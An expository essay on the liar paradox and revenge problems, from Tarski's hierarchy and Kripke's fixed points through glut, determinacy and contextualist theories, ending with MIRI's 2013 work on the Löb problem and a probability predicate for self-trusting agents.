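# The revenge of the liar and the limits on an agent's truth predicate for itself

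## The liar, Tarski's theorem and Kripke's fixed points, up to 1975

The liar paradox is a contradiction that follows, by apparently ordinary reasoning, from a sentence about its own truth or falsity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* attributes the oldest known version to Eubulides of Miletus, who asked in the fourth century BCE whether a man who says he is lying speaks truly. In the twentieth century logicians turned the puzzle into a theorem about what a language can express about its own sentences. Attempts to get around the theorem often lead to a new paradox stated in the solution's own terms, which logicians call revenge. Since 2013, researchers who want a reasoning agent to describe its own beliefs have also worked on this obstacle, and have tried giving the agent probabilities in place of a notion of truth.

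The simplest version of the liar paradox is the sentence "This sentence is false." If it is true, things are as it describes, so it is false. If it is false, things are again as it describes, so it is true. Most people soon reply that the sentence is neither true nor false, and that the argument fails because it depends on the sentence being one or the other.

The reply fails if the sentence is reworded as "This sentence is not true". Suppose again that it is neither true nor false. Then it is not true, which is exactly what it states, so it is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains, "not true" covers both false sentences and any that lack a truth value, so adding a third category does not avoid the paradox.

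This is the simplest form of revenge, in which a solution to a paradox introduces a new notion (here, "neither true nor false") that either yields another paradox or has to stay out of the language to avoid one. Inventing a different category does not obviously help. *Prolegomenon to future revenge* (Beall, 2007) considers an arbitrary label for liar sentences, say "defective". If being defective implies being untrue, the old argument still works. If it does not, one can write "This sentence is either not true or defective". The same reasoning then leads either to a contradiction or to a sentence that is both true and defective, which is awkward for anyone who introduced the label to mark sentences we ought to reject.

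### Names, diagonal sentences and the contradiction

A sceptic might blame the phrase "this sentence". Logicians therefore rebuild the liar from parts that are harder to dispute, beginning with names. The subject of "is true" has to be a noun or something that works like one, as Alfred Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, pointed out, so a speaker who calls a sentence true must use a name for it. Quotation marks are the usual way to make such a name. A truth predicate, written Tr, is an expression that applies to names of sentences and is meant to hold of exactly the true ones. Tarski's test for whether it does so is now called the T-schema:

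For every sentence A, Tr('A') if and only if A.

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence of the language.

Next comes self-reference. It needs no pronoun, only an operation on strings of symbols. Let *filling* a string mean replacing the sign # in it with the whole string in quotation marks. Now fill the string

the result of filling # is not true

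and the outcome is

the result of filling 'the result of filling # is not true' is not true.

This sentence is about the result of a certain filling, and that result is the sentence itself. The example is a variant of one in *The Liar Paradox Is a Real Problem* (Weaver 2017). Weaver's example puts a method of Kurt Gödel's into English.

Gödel's own version gives every formula a code number. Let Q(n) be the code of the sentence made by putting the numeral for n into formula number n. Q is computable, so elementary arithmetic can express it. If the language also has a truth predicate Tr, it contains the formula "not Tr(Q(x))", which has some code n. Putting the numeral for n into this formula gives the sentence "not Tr(Q(n))", whose own code is Q(n), so the sentence is about itself. A diagonal sentence is one built in this way to be equivalent to a statement about itself. The liar sentence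 L is the diagonal sentence equivalent to "not Tr('L')".

The construction also undermines another popular reply, that the liar is meaningless and so makes no claim. Someone who gives this reply will still want to assert that L is not true, naming L by quotation. But the quotation and the description "the result of filling..." name the same string. Replacing the quotation with the description, as in going from "17 is prime" to "15 + 2 is prime", turns the assertion into L itself. Weaver argued that anyone who keeps the reply must therefore say that substituting equals for equals can turn a meaningful truth into nonsense.

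The contradiction now takes nine lines.

1. Tr('L') or not Tr('L'). *(excluded middle)*
2. Suppose first that Tr('L').
3. Then L. *(T-schema, left to right)*
4. Then not Tr('L'), which contradicts line 2. *(construction of L)*
5. Suppose instead that not Tr('L').
6. Then L. *(construction of L)*
7. Then Tr('L'), which contradicts line 5. *(T-schema, right to left)*
8. Either way, Tr('L') and not Tr('L').
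9. Therefore any sentence whatever. *(in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction)*

The derivation uses excluded middle once and the T-schema twice, once in each direction. Dropping excluded middle alone does not block the contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives it without line 1: suppose Tr('L'), derive "not Tr('L')" as above, and conclude by reductio that not Tr('L'); that is L, so Tr('L'). A logician who wants to keep the whole T-schema must therefore either weaken reductio too, or accept line 8, treat L as a glut (both true and false) and reject the step to line 9.

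### Tarski's theorem and the hierarchy of languages

Tarski called a language semantically closed if it has names for its own sentences and a truth predicate for them, and if its speakers can assert every instance of the T-schema in it. Such a language is inconsistent if its logic is classical, by the derivation above. Tarski thought changing the logic was too drastic to pursue, so he kept classical logic and gave up semantic closure.

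Tarski's theorem, part of the work on truth he published in Polish in 1933 and in German in 1935, is that a consistent classical language with enough arithmetic cannot define its own truth predicate. Suppose some formula of the language satisfied every instance of the T-schema. "Enough arithmetic" means enough to express the coding and the function Q, so the language has a diagonal sentence equivalent to the claim that the formula does not hold of that very sentence. Lines 1 to 8 then give a contradiction. The theorem rules out a definable truth predicate but not self-reference in general, since arithmetic has many harmless sentences about themselves.

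Truth for a language is still definable from outside. Tarski distinguished the object language, whose truth we want to define, from the metalanguage, in which we define it. The metalanguage must contain the object language, or a translation of it, and names for all the object language's sentences. It must also have extra logical strength, which Tarski called being "essentially richer". He showed that this extra strength is both necessary and sufficient for defining truth. The definition first specifies which objects satisfy the simplest formulas, such as "x is greater than y", and then how the satisfaction of a compound formula depends on its parts.

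The metalanguage cannot define its own truth either, so it needs a further metalanguage, and so on. Level 0 has no truth predicate. Level 1 has "true-1", which applies to the sentences of level 0, and level 2 has "true-2", which applies to those of level 1. This hierarchy makes the liar harmless. "This sentence is not true-1" is a sentence of level 1, and "true-1" holds only of sentences of level 0. So the sentence is not true-1, and at level 2 we can call it true-2 without contradiction.

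The revenge problem arises when we talk about the levels in general. Let R be the sentence "R is not true at any level". *Truth and the Liar Paradox* (Weaver 2011) discusses a sentence of this form. If R were true at some level, then what it states would hold, so it would be true at none. R is therefore not true at any level. This proves R, yet no truth predicate in the hierarchy applies to it. A defender of the hierarchy can answer that "true at some level" is not a legitimate predicate. But the defender needs some such phrase to explain the theory, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every view with levels faces the problem of saying why the predicate is illegitimate.

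The hierarchy also fits ordinary speech badly. The best-known objection, in Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), uses an example from Watergate. John Dean, Nixon's former counsel, asserts that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false, and Nixon asserts that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each means to include the other's remark. If each use of "false" has a level, Dean's must have a higher level than Nixon's to cover Nixon's claim, and Nixon's must have a higher level than Dean's, which is impossible.

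Yet we can often tell who is right. Suppose Dean has made another statement about Watergate that is true. Then Nixon's claim is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate was also false, Dean's claim is true. We can work this out without assigning levels in advance, which a speaker usually couldn't do anyway, since the right level would depend on everything the other person had ever said.

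Kripke also concluded from such cases that an ordinary sentence about truth can turn out to be paradoxical if the facts are unfavorable. Suppose Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Nothing is intrinsically wrong with that sentence. But suppose also that Nixon's assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false, except for one more, that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. If Jones's other remarks on the subject are all true, both claims are paradoxical. Inspecting their grammar or meaning would not have revealed this, so a theory that excludes paradoxical sentences in advance will either miss some or exclude good sentences too.

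### Kripke's construction

Kripke wanted a single truth predicate that applies to sentences containing that same predicate. *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, an MIT handout, begins with the obstacle to this in classical semantics. A classical interpretation of Tr is a set of sentences, and Tr holds of everything in the set and fails of everything else. No such set contains exactly the true sentences, because of L, the sentence "not Tr('L')". If L is in the set, then L is false, so the set contains a falsehood. If L is not in the set, then L is true, so the set omits a truth.

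Kripke avoided this by letting the truth predicate, Tr, be partial. Tr has an extension, the sentences it is true of, and an anti-extension, the things it is false of. The two never overlap, but they need not cover everything. A sentence outside both is in a gap, meaning that Tr is neither true nor false of it.

Compound sentences then need rules for gaps. Kripke mainly used the strong Kleene scheme, which the logician Stephen Kleene had devised for partially defined functions. Negation swaps true and false and leaves "neither" alone. "And" and "or" work as follows, with the order of A and B making no difference:

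| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | neither | neither | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| neither | neither | neither | neither |
| neither | false | false | neither |
| false | false | false | false |

The table gives a compound sentence a value whenever the parts that already have values determine it. "Snow is white or L" is true because "Snow is white" is true. "Every" behaves like a long "and", and "some" like a long "or". Kripke insisted that "neither" marks the absence of a truth value rather than a third one, just as a function may be undefined for some inputs.

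The construction starts from an ordinary classical language, such as that of arithmetic, and adds Tr, whose extension and anti-extension are both empty at stage 0. Sentences without Tr have their usual values at this stage, and some sentences with Tr, such as "2+2=4 or L", have values too. At stage 1, the extension of Tr consists of the sentences that were true at stage 0, and the anti-extension consists of those that were false, together with anything that isn't a sentence. More sentences acquire values now that Tr is partly interpreted, and these go into the extension or anti-extension at stage 2. Beall pictured the process as writing two large books, one of truths and one of falsehoods, chapter by chapter.

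Kripke's construction depends on a property of the Kleene rules that he called monotonicity. Filling a gap can give a value to a sentence that had none, but it never changes or removes a value already given. The extension and anti-extension can therefore only grow.

After all the finite stages comes stage ω, where Tr's extension contains everything that was in its extension at any earlier stage, and likewise for its anti-extension. The process then continues as before. Some sentences get no value at any finite stage. In the endless list "2+2=4", "'2+2=4' is true", "'"2+2=4" is true' is true", and so on, each item gets its value one stage later than the one before it, so the claim that *every* item is true gets no value until stage ω. In Tarski's hierarchy that claim would need a language above all the finite levels, and Kripke complained that nobody had yet defined such languages in print.

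The process must reach a stage that changes nothing, because every earlier stage decides at least one new sentence, the sentences form a set, and the sequence of stages can continue past the size of any set. For the language of arithmetic, this happens at the first ordinal (a number for a position in an infinite sequence) too large for any computable ordering of the natural numbers to reach. The extension of Tr is then exactly the set of true sentences, and the sentences in its anti-extension are exactly the false ones. This interpretation is a Kripke fixed point, which means that A and Tr('A') always have the same status under it, whether true, false or neither. The fixed point reached from an empty start is the least one, meaning that every other Kripke fixed point agrees with all the values it assigns.

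Four sentences show how this works out. The truth-teller is the diagonal sentence equivalent to its own truth, in English "This sentence is true".

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Least fixed point | Other fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2+2=4 | true | true | true | true |
| '2+2=4' is true | neither | true | true | true |
| Liar | neither | neither | neither | always neither |
| Truth-teller | neither | neither | neither | true in some, false in some |

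The liar and the truth-teller lack a truth value at every stage for the same reason. Each could get a value at a given stage only if Tr already held or failed of it, which would require it to have a value at an earlier stage, and neither has one at stage 0. Kripke called a sentence grounded if it has a value in the least fixed point, so both are ungrounded.

The liar and the truth-teller differ once we change the starting point. If we begin with only the truth-teller in the extension of Tr, it is true at stage 0, at every later stage, and in the fixed point where the process ends. If we begin with it in the anti-extension, it ends up false. Either choice is consistent and neither has any basis, which matches the common reaction that the truth-teller is more idle than contradictory. The liar, L, has no truth value in any fixed point, whatever the starting point. If L were true in some fixed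 point, it would belong to the extension of Tr, and since L is equivalent to "not Tr('L')", it would also belong to the anti-extension. The two cannot overlap, and the same argument rules out L being false. Kripke made the intuitive difference between the two sentences exact by defining a paradoxical sentence as one that has no value in any fixed point.

Kripke's construction also gives the right verdicts on Nixon's and Dean's claims. Suppose Dean's other statement is true and doesn't contain the word "true". It has its value at stage 0, so Nixon's sweeping claim becomes false at stage 1. If Nixon's remaining assertions are plain falsehoods, Dean's claim becomes true at stage 2. The facts determine these levels, whereas Tarski's hierarchy would have required the speakers to choose them. Kripke's language can also define every truth predicate in the finite hierarchy, since "true-1" can be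 defined as "true, and free of the word 'true'", and the higher predicates can be defined in the same way.

The construction gives up part of classical logic. Excluded middle fails for L, and reductio fails with it. The T-schema holds only in the sense that L and Tr('L') have the same status in the model. The sentence "Tr('L') if and only if L" is itself neither true nor false, because neither half is true or false.

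### The revenge that Kripke conceded

L is not true in the least fixed point, because no stage of the construction puts L into the extension of Tr. The natural way to say this in the language is "not Tr('L')", but that sentence is equivalent to L, so it is also neither true nor false. If it were true, L would be true, and the contradiction would return. So although the language contains its own truth predicate, its speakers cannot use that predicate to state truly what the construction shows, that L is not true.

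Kripke himself doubted that a universal language, one that can express everything anyone can state, was possible, and he gave two reasons why his own language was not universal. First, the construction is carried out in a set-theoretic metalanguage. Second, the metalanguage can express truths about the object language that the object language cannot, including that the liar is not true. He allowed that needing a metalanguage might be a weakness of the theory, and wrote that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us."

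Kripke also argued in defence of his model that philosophers introduced the terms "grounded" and "paradoxical" after reflecting on how truth works, so the model may still be a fair picture of everyday speech before such reflection. This defence seems good for those technical terms but weaker for "not true", which is ordinary English. Kripke had to assign the sense in which we call the liar "not true" to a later stage in the development of the language. Beall cautioned critics that "not true in the model" is a notion of classical set theory, so showing that the model language lacks this notion does not yet show that it lacks anything English has.

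Kripke considered a way to express in the language itself that the liar sentence L is not true. It keeps the extension of Tr from a fixed point and makes Tr false of everything else. This "closing off" removes the gaps and restores classical logic, and "not Tr('L')" becomes true. But L is equivalent to that sentence, so L is now true as well, while Tr is still false of it. Tr is therefore no longer a truth predicate for its own language. It holds only of the sentences that were true before the closing off. By Tarski's theorem, the predicate that holds of exactly the true sentences of the new language belongs to a metalanguage.

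## Revenge against gaps, gluts and determinacy, 1975 to 2026

After Kripke, much of the work on the liar tried to express within the language what he had left to the metalanguage. Graham Priest described a general way to attack such attempts. Every theory of truth picks out some sentences as fit to assert, which Priest called the "Good Guys", and leaves the rest. A diagonal sentence can then state that it belongs to the rest. In a theory where every sentence is either true or false, that sentence is the ordinary liar, so Priest regards revenge as the same paradox in a new setting. Murzi and Rossi were sympathetic in *Generalized Revenge* (2019), but pointed out that this recipe does not by itself produce a paradox for a particular theory. How serious a problem the new sentence poses, and what one can say in reply, depends on the proposed solution to the liar.

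### Gluts, "just true" and Curry's sentence

Priest's own solution is to accept the contradiction. His logic LP (for "Logic of Paradox") uses the same table as Kripke's construction, but the middle value now means "both true and false", and a sentence with that value can be asserted. An argument is valid if its conclusion is assertible whenever its premises are. "A or not A" is then always assertible, but a contradiction no longer implies everything, because L and "not L" are both assertible while "1=0" is simply false. Priest therefore rejects only the last line of the liar derivation. The truth predicate comes from a variant of Kripke's construction in which the extension and anti-extension may overlap but must together cover everything.

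Gluts seem to have an advantage here. Someone who believes in gaps cannot truly state that L is not true, whereas Priest can state that L is both true and false. The advantage is smaller than it looks. Suppose truth is transparent, meaning that A and Tr('A') can replace each other anywhere, and read "false" as "has a true negation". Then:

1. Not (Tr('L') or Tr('not L')). *(L is neither true nor false)*
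2. Not Tr('L') and not Tr('not L'). *(De Morgan's law)*
3. Not L and not not L. *(transparency)*
4. Not L and L. *(double negation)*
5. Tr('not L') and Tr('L'). *(transparency: L is both true and false)*

Each step also works in reverse, so the two descriptions are equivalent, and the steps don't depend on anything special about L. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, both camps must therefore state their positions carefully. A gap theorist can reject both descriptions of L, provided that rejecting a sentence is different from accepting its negation, while a glut theorist can accept both.

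The harder problem for gluts concerns ordinary sentences. Priest would presumably like to say that "2+2=4" is *just* true, meaning true and not also false. The obvious translation is "Tr('A') and not Tr('not A')". By transparency, this is equivalent to "A and not not A", which is equivalent to A. So "L is just true" is equivalent to L, which Priest accepts, and "just true" does not exclude gluts as intended.

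We cannot add a stronger predicate J to the language, where J('A') is just true if A is just true and just false otherwise. Let M be the diagonal sentence equivalent to "not J('M')". If M is just true, then J('M') is just true, so M is just false. If M is not just true, then J('M') is just false, so M is just true. Calling M a glut doesn't help, because a glut is not just true and the second case applies.

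The usual reply is that J expresses nothing coherent. "Not J" is a form of Boolean negation, which turns every sentence that is not simply true into a simple truth. Priest, Beall and Hartry Field have all rejected Boolean negation as incoherent, according to Murzi and Rossi. A glut theorist can also convey that "2+2=4" is not a glut by rejecting its negation. This works for single sentences but is less useful for general claims, such as that no theorem of arithmetic is a glut, because rejection is a speaker's act and cannot form part of a longer sentence.

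Haskell Curry's paradox causes a different difficulty, because it doesn't need negation. Let K be the diagonal sentence equivalent to "if Tr('K') then 1=0".

1. Suppose Tr('K').
2. Then K. *(T-schema)*
3. Then 1=0. *(construction of K, with line 1)*
4. So if Tr('K') then 1=0. *(lines 1 to 3)*
5. So K, and therefore Tr('K'). *(construction of K, T-schema)*
6. So 1=0. *(lines 4 and 5)*

Line 3 uses detachment, the rule that takes us from A and "if A then B" to B. If "if A then B" just means "not A or B", detachment fails in LP. L and "not L" are both assertible, so "not L or 1=0" is assertible too, but 1=0 isn't. K can then be a glut like the liar, but this conditional doesn't support the most basic inference we make with "if".

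If we add a conditional that does obey detachment, K can't be a glut, because K and Tr('K') would both be assertible and 1=0 would follow. The glut theorist then has to stop the argument elsewhere, typically at line 4, which uses the assumption in line 1 twice. This is possible, but it gives Curry's sentence a different solution from the liar's. Priest has argued that paradoxes with a common structure should have a common solution, so he needs a reason to think the structures differ. Beall has instead defended doing without detachment.

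### Determinacy without end

Kripke's language also lacks a good conditional. With "if" read as above, even "if L then L" has no truth value. Field added a conditional for which "if A then A" and every instance of the T-schema always hold. The logician Solomon Feferman had complained in 1984 that "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning" was possible in Kripke's logic. Vann McGee, in *Field’s Logic of Truth*, judged that with Field's conditional "something very much like sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on". Field has kept developing the theory, most recently in "Revisionism revisited" (2026).

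The new conditional also lets Field define an operator Det, read "determinately". Rossi (2018), in *Model-theoretic semantics and revenge paradoxes*, lists its rules:

- From "if A then B", infer "if Det(A) then Det(B)".
- From A, infer Det(A).
- If Det(A), then A.
- From "if A then not A", infer not Det(A).

L is equivalent to "not Tr('L')", and so to "not L". It follows that "if L then not L", and from this the last rule gives "not Det(L)". The language can now state that the liar is not determinately true, which Kripke's language could not.

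Revenge comes from the diagonal sentence L₁, which is equivalent to "not Det(L₁)". If Field asserted that L₁ is not determinately true, he would be asserting L₁, and the second rule would then give Det(L₁), a contradiction. But he can assert the slightly weaker claim that L₁ is not *determinately determinately* true. By the third rule, if Det(L₁) then L₁, and so, by the construction of L₁, not Det(L₁). The last rule then gives "not Det(Det(L₁))" from "if Det(L₁) then not Det(L₁)".

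We can then write L₂, equivalent to "not Det(Det(L₂))", and the same argument shows that L₂ is not determinately determinately determinately true. Each operator is stronger than the one before. Field uses the truth predicate to continue past all the finite stages, for example by defining an operator meaning "determinately true however many times we repeat 'determinately'", and then repeating that operator. We can describe the defect of every liar in the series with a later operator.

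Suppose a single word, BDet, covered all of them, where BDet(A) has the value true when A does, and false otherwise. Let B be equivalent to "not BDet(B)". If B has the value true, then BDet(B) does too, so B has the value false. If B has any other value, BDet(B) has the value false, so B has the value true. Both cases are contradictory, so the language cannot contain such an operator.

Field answered that a unified notion of indeterminacy is "ultimately unintelligible". BDet's definition mentions a value in a mathematical model, and Field argued that having the value true in a model is not the same as being true. His example is a model of set theory that contains only the sets below the first inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the usual axioms cannot prove it exists. The sentence "There are inaccessible cardinals" must be true for us to build this model, but it is false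 in the model. He thought that we build models to show that a theory doesn't collapse, and that we shouldn't expect to learn from them what "determinate" means.

This seems to show merely that BDet is badly defined. Rossi objected that we can characterize much the same notion without mentioning models, by keeping the rules for Det and adding excluded middle for it, "Det(A) or not Det(A)". L₁ then yields a contradiction. If Det(L₁), then L₁, so not Det(L₁). If not Det(L₁), then L₁, so Det(L₁). Field must therefore deny that "determinately" could obey excluded middle, and his reason can't be that the notion was defined from a model. Scambler's *Ineffability and Revenge* (2020), building on work by Philip Welch, examines a more technical worry, an "ineffable liar" for Field's theory whose defect none of the operators in the series can express.

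### Classical theories that prove what they classify as defective

Other logicians keep classical logic and limit the T-schema to well-behaved sentences. Closing off Kripke's construction has this effect, since the T-schema then holds for every sentence if Tr applies to it or to its negation. Later theories by Feferman (2008) and by Kentaro Fujimoto and Volker Halbach (2024) add a separate determinacy predicate and prove that the liar is not determinate.

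William Reinhardt in 1986 and Andrew Bacon in 2015 found a problem for all such theories. Suppose the theory has a predicate H that marks the well-behaved sentences, and proves, for every sentence A, that H('A') implies "Tr('A') if and only if A". Let C be the diagonal sentence equivalent to "if H('C') then not Tr('C')".

1. Suppose H('C').
2. Then Tr('C') if and only if C. *(restricted T-schema)*
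3. Also, C if and only if not Tr('C'). *(construction of C, with line 1)*
4. So Tr('C') if and only if not Tr('C'), a contradiction.
5. Therefore not H('C').
6. Therefore, if H('C') then not Tr('C'). *(the "if" part is false)*
7. Therefore C. *(construction of C)*

There is no inconsistency here, but the theory proves both C and that C is not well-behaved. Its supporters therefore cannot adopt the rule that whatever they prove is well-behaved, since that rule would give H('C') and contradict line 5. This is uncomfortable if we were supposed to use H to decide which sentences to take seriously. Similarly, a standard classical version of Kripke's theory proves both the liar sentence L and that L is not true.

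The best defence is to accept that we may assert some things that aren't true, as Tim Maudlin has argued at length. This fits the idea behind Kripke's construction, in which a sentence's truth must trace back to sentences without the word "true", so L and C don't count as true even though we have good arguments for them. But it is odd to prove a sentence and then say that it isn't true. This happens in the system of *Visibility Theory* (2026), where the revenge sentence is equivalent to "I am neither true nor step-identical", and being step-identical is roughly what lets the usual truth principles apply. The system proves this sentence, and also proves that it is neither true nor step-identical. *Visibility Theory* calls this outcome desirable.

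### A paradox about being paradoxical

Murzi and Rossi built a counterpart of Bacon's argument for non-classical theories, which keep the truth principles and restrict the logic. They began from something supporters count as an advantage of these theories, that they still allow classical reasoning about ordinary matters such as arithmetic. Each theory has a test for when a sentence A permits classical reasoning.

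| Kind of theory | What it gives up | Test for classical reasoning about A | New predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps (strong Kleene) | Reductio in general | "A or not A" holds | paradoxical |
| Gluts (LP) | A contradiction implies everything | "A and not A" implies absurdity | unparadoxical |
| Non-contractive | Counting two uses of an assumption as one | "If A, then A and A" holds | paradoxical |
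| Non-transitive | Joining a proof of A to a proof from A | The two proofs can be joined | unparadoxical |

"Absurdity" here is a sentence that implies everything. In a gap theory, a sentence is paradoxical if assuming excluded middle for it leads to absurdity. The predicate Par should therefore obey two rules:

- *Par-introduction:* if "A or not A" leads to absurdity, infer Par('A').
- *Par-elimination:* from Par('A') and "A or not A", infer absurdity.

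Murzi and Rossi motivated these rules with a student, Lois, who uses Par-introduction when she mistakenly assumes excluded middle for the liar, derives absurdity and concludes that the liar is paradoxical. Par-elimination applies when someone supposes that a remark of hers is paradoxical, then proves excluded middle for it and has to conclude that something has gone wrong.

Let S be the diagonal sentence equivalent to "if Tr('S') then Par('S')", where "if" has its Kleene meaning, so S is equivalent to "not Tr('S') or Par('S')". The derivation below slightly shortens theirs.

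1. Assume "S or not S".
2. If not S, then not Tr('S'), which gives S. So S holds in either case.
3. Then Tr('S'), and since "not Tr('S') or Par('S')" also holds, Par('S').
4. Lines 1 and 3 give absurdity. *(Par-elimination)*
5. So Par('S'), with no assumptions left. *(Par-introduction, lines 1 to 4)*
6. So "not Tr('S') or Par('S')", which is S.
7. So "S or not S".
8. Lines 5 and 7 give absurdity. *(Par-elimination)*

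The argument uses excluded middle only as an assumption, so gap theorists cannot block it at the point where they block the liar. For gluts, Murzi and Rossi used the sentence "I am not true, and I am unparadoxical", with matching rules for "unparadoxical". They found similar derivations for the other two families.

A defender of a non-contractive theory could split paradoxicality into several notions by counting how often the argument uses the assumption. The derivation for these theories appears to treat "paradoxical with two uses" and "paradoxical with five uses" as the same. Murzi and Rossi replied that non-contractive logicians blame repeated use, whatever the number. They had already argued in *Non-contractability and Revenge* (2018) that non-contractive theories cannot express a single notion of defectiveness.

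Another objection is that Par looks like a provability predicate. Löb's theorem shows that if an ordinary mathematical theory proves "if A is provable, then A" for every A, it proves everything, so perhaps Par-elimination was never reasonable. Murzi and Rossi replied that one could use Tarski's theorem to dismiss the rules for truth in the same way, which their opponents refuse to do.

Lucas Rosenblatt gave the most developed reply for gap theories, and Rosenblatt and Gallovich (2022) extended it in *Paradoxicality in Kripke's Theory of Truth*. He added "paradoxical" to the language by extending Kripke's construction. Par('A') is true at an interpretation if A has no truth value at any Kripke fixed point that extends that interpretation. The liar meets this condition, so the language can truly state that the liar is paradoxical. S does not meet it, because S is true at some of these fixed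 points and has no value at others, so "S is paradoxical" is neither true nor false.

Which rule fails for S depends on how we define validity. If a valid argument only has to preserve truth at the one intended interpretation, Par-elimination holds and Par-introduction fails, because "S or not S" is not true there and so trivially implies absurdity, but Par('S') isn't true either. If a valid argument has to preserve truth at every extending fixed point, Par-introduction holds and Par-elimination fails, because S and Par('S') are both true at some of them. Rosenblatt and Gallovich think either loss is acceptable. On the first definition, Par-introduction still holds for all liar-like sentences, and on the second, a weaker form of Par-elimination still holds.

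In the talk abstract *Revenge*, Murzi answered that this splits the notion of paradoxicality much as Tarski split truth. The complaint has some force, since no single definition of "follows from" supports both Lois's inference and the one about her remark. But Tarski's hierarchy had to split truth even for harmless sentences, whereas Rosenblatt's predicate classifies the liar and its relatives as expected. Murzi also discussed a proposal by Luca Incurvati and Julian Schlöder that keeps a single notion of paradoxicality and instead bans paradoxical uses of the rules for truth and similar notions inside an argument from an assumption.

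### Accepting revenge

Some philosophers think that revenge is what a theory of the liar should explain. Charles Parsons, who took this view in 1974, noted that someone could easily write "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" without realizing that they are in room 101. If we conclude that the sentence is defective and expresses no proposition, the usual revenge reasoning leads us to conclude that it is also true.

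Contextualists such as Parsons, Tyler Burge and Michael Glanzberg hold that both conclusions are right, because the context changed between them. For Burge, "true" has a hidden level that the context sets. The sentence on the board is not true at level i, and is therefore true at a higher level k. These levels resemble Tarski's hierarchy, but speakers don't need to choose them in advance. Listeners pick a level that makes sense of the conversation, which gives Burge an answer to Kripke's example of Nixon and Dean. Parsons and Glanzberg locate the change in quantifiers. "Everyone is here" is usually about a limited group, and "there is a proposition that this sentence expresses" likewise ranges over a limited domain, which grows once we start to discuss the sentence.

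Critics ask what evidence, apart from the paradox, supports any of this. Murzi and Rossi, in *Reflection principles and the liar in context*, tried to explain why the context has to change. They compared the liar reasoning to reflection principles in arithmetic, which let someone who accepts a theory also accept that it is sound, and so move to a stronger theory. They applied the same explanation to Bacon's argument.

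Contextualists also face a revenge sentence, "This sentence is not true in any context." If "any context" covers every context, the contextualist cannot move to a wider one, and the paradox returns. Glanzberg accepts the consequence that no quantifier ranges over absolutely everything. That claim is hard to state without seeming to quantify over everything. Rossi, however, has argued that contextualists can allow unrestricted quantifiers.

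Roy Cook's "Embracing revenge" (2007) accepts a similar open-endedness for truth values. Suppose a theory has the values true, false and some further ones. The sentence "This sentence is false or has one of those further values" cannot consistently have any of these values, so Cook gives it a new one, in a new language. That language can describe the old one completely, but it has its own revenge sentence, which needs another value and another language. Later versions of the theory add "is paradoxical" and can express the difference between the liar and the truth-teller, which have the same status in Kripke's least fixed point. Every revenge sentence gets a status that some language can state, but the sequence of languages has no last member, and no language in it can describe all of them.

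## A probability predicate in place of a truth predicate, 2013

A philosopher can accept an endless sequence of languages, each able to describe the one before, but this is a worse outcome for a reasoning agent that has to rely on its own conclusions. Such an agent may store the result of a long calculation and act on it next year without repeating it, or write a new version of its own program and hand control to it. Either way, it needs reason to believe that the later system's conclusions will be true, and that system is usually at least as strong as the agent is now.

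Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, worked on this problem at workshops in 2012 and 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes their model, in which agents approve the building of successors much like themselves, with similar goals. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, if all the agents reason from the same axioms, an agent that trusts a successor must be able to prove that the successor's conclusions will be true. A theorem about provability makes such a proof impossible for most agents of the obvious design.

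### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent theory with enough arithmetic and with axioms that a computer can list, and let Prov('A') be the arithmetical sentence stating that T proves A. Löb's theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* dates to 1953, is this:

If T proves "if Prov('A') then A", then T proves A.

So unless T proves A, it cannot prove that its own proofs of A would be reliable. When A is "1=0", the theorem implies that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

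The proof is Curry's argument with provability in place of truth. Quinn Maurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, set it out in roughly the following way. Assume that T proves "if Prov('A') then A", and let D be the diagonal sentence equivalent to "if Prov('D') then A". Then reason inside T:

1. Suppose Prov('D').
2. Then T proves "if Prov('D') then A". *(construction of D)*
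3. T also proves "Prov('D')". *(T can check its own proofs)*
4. So Prov('A'). *(lines 2 and 3)*
5. So A. *(the assumption about T)*
6. So if Prov('D') then A, which gives D. *(lines 1 to 5)*
7. This is a proof of D in T, so Prov('D').
8. So A. *(lines 6 and 7)*

Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove from T, and its proposed successor also uses T. The successor will press a button only after proving that pressing it is safe. The agent wants to conclude that if the successor presses the button, pressing it is safe. That step has the form "if Prov('A') then A", so the agent can take it only if it can already prove that the button is safe, and then it hardly needs the successor's judgment. The agent can vouch for a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can only vouch for a still weaker one. Yudkowsky calls this loss of strength at each step the "Löb Problem" in his announcement,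 *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Limits on memory and computing time don't obviously remove the problem, since Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with bounded resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

Some readers of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* doubted that the problem mattered. One argued that few human-level AI systems would depend on a proof system. This was a reasonable prediction, since today's large language models don't reason from fixed axioms. Paul Christiano, who had the idea behind the 2013 result, answered that the question went beyond proof strength to whether a system can think "Everything I think is pretty likely to be true" in a formalism where ordinary logic still works. Amin still proposes a proof-based design in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, which would require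 systems that modify themselves to attach a proof to each modification.

### The case for probabilities

Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász set out their answer in the draft paper *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). In its introduction, as quoted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, they call Kripke's approach "somewhat unsatisfying" because a language with gaps has no predicate that tests whether a sentence falls in one, and because nothing limits how many sentences do. The gaps include many sentences that are useful to someone interested in self-reference, as well as the paradoxical ones.

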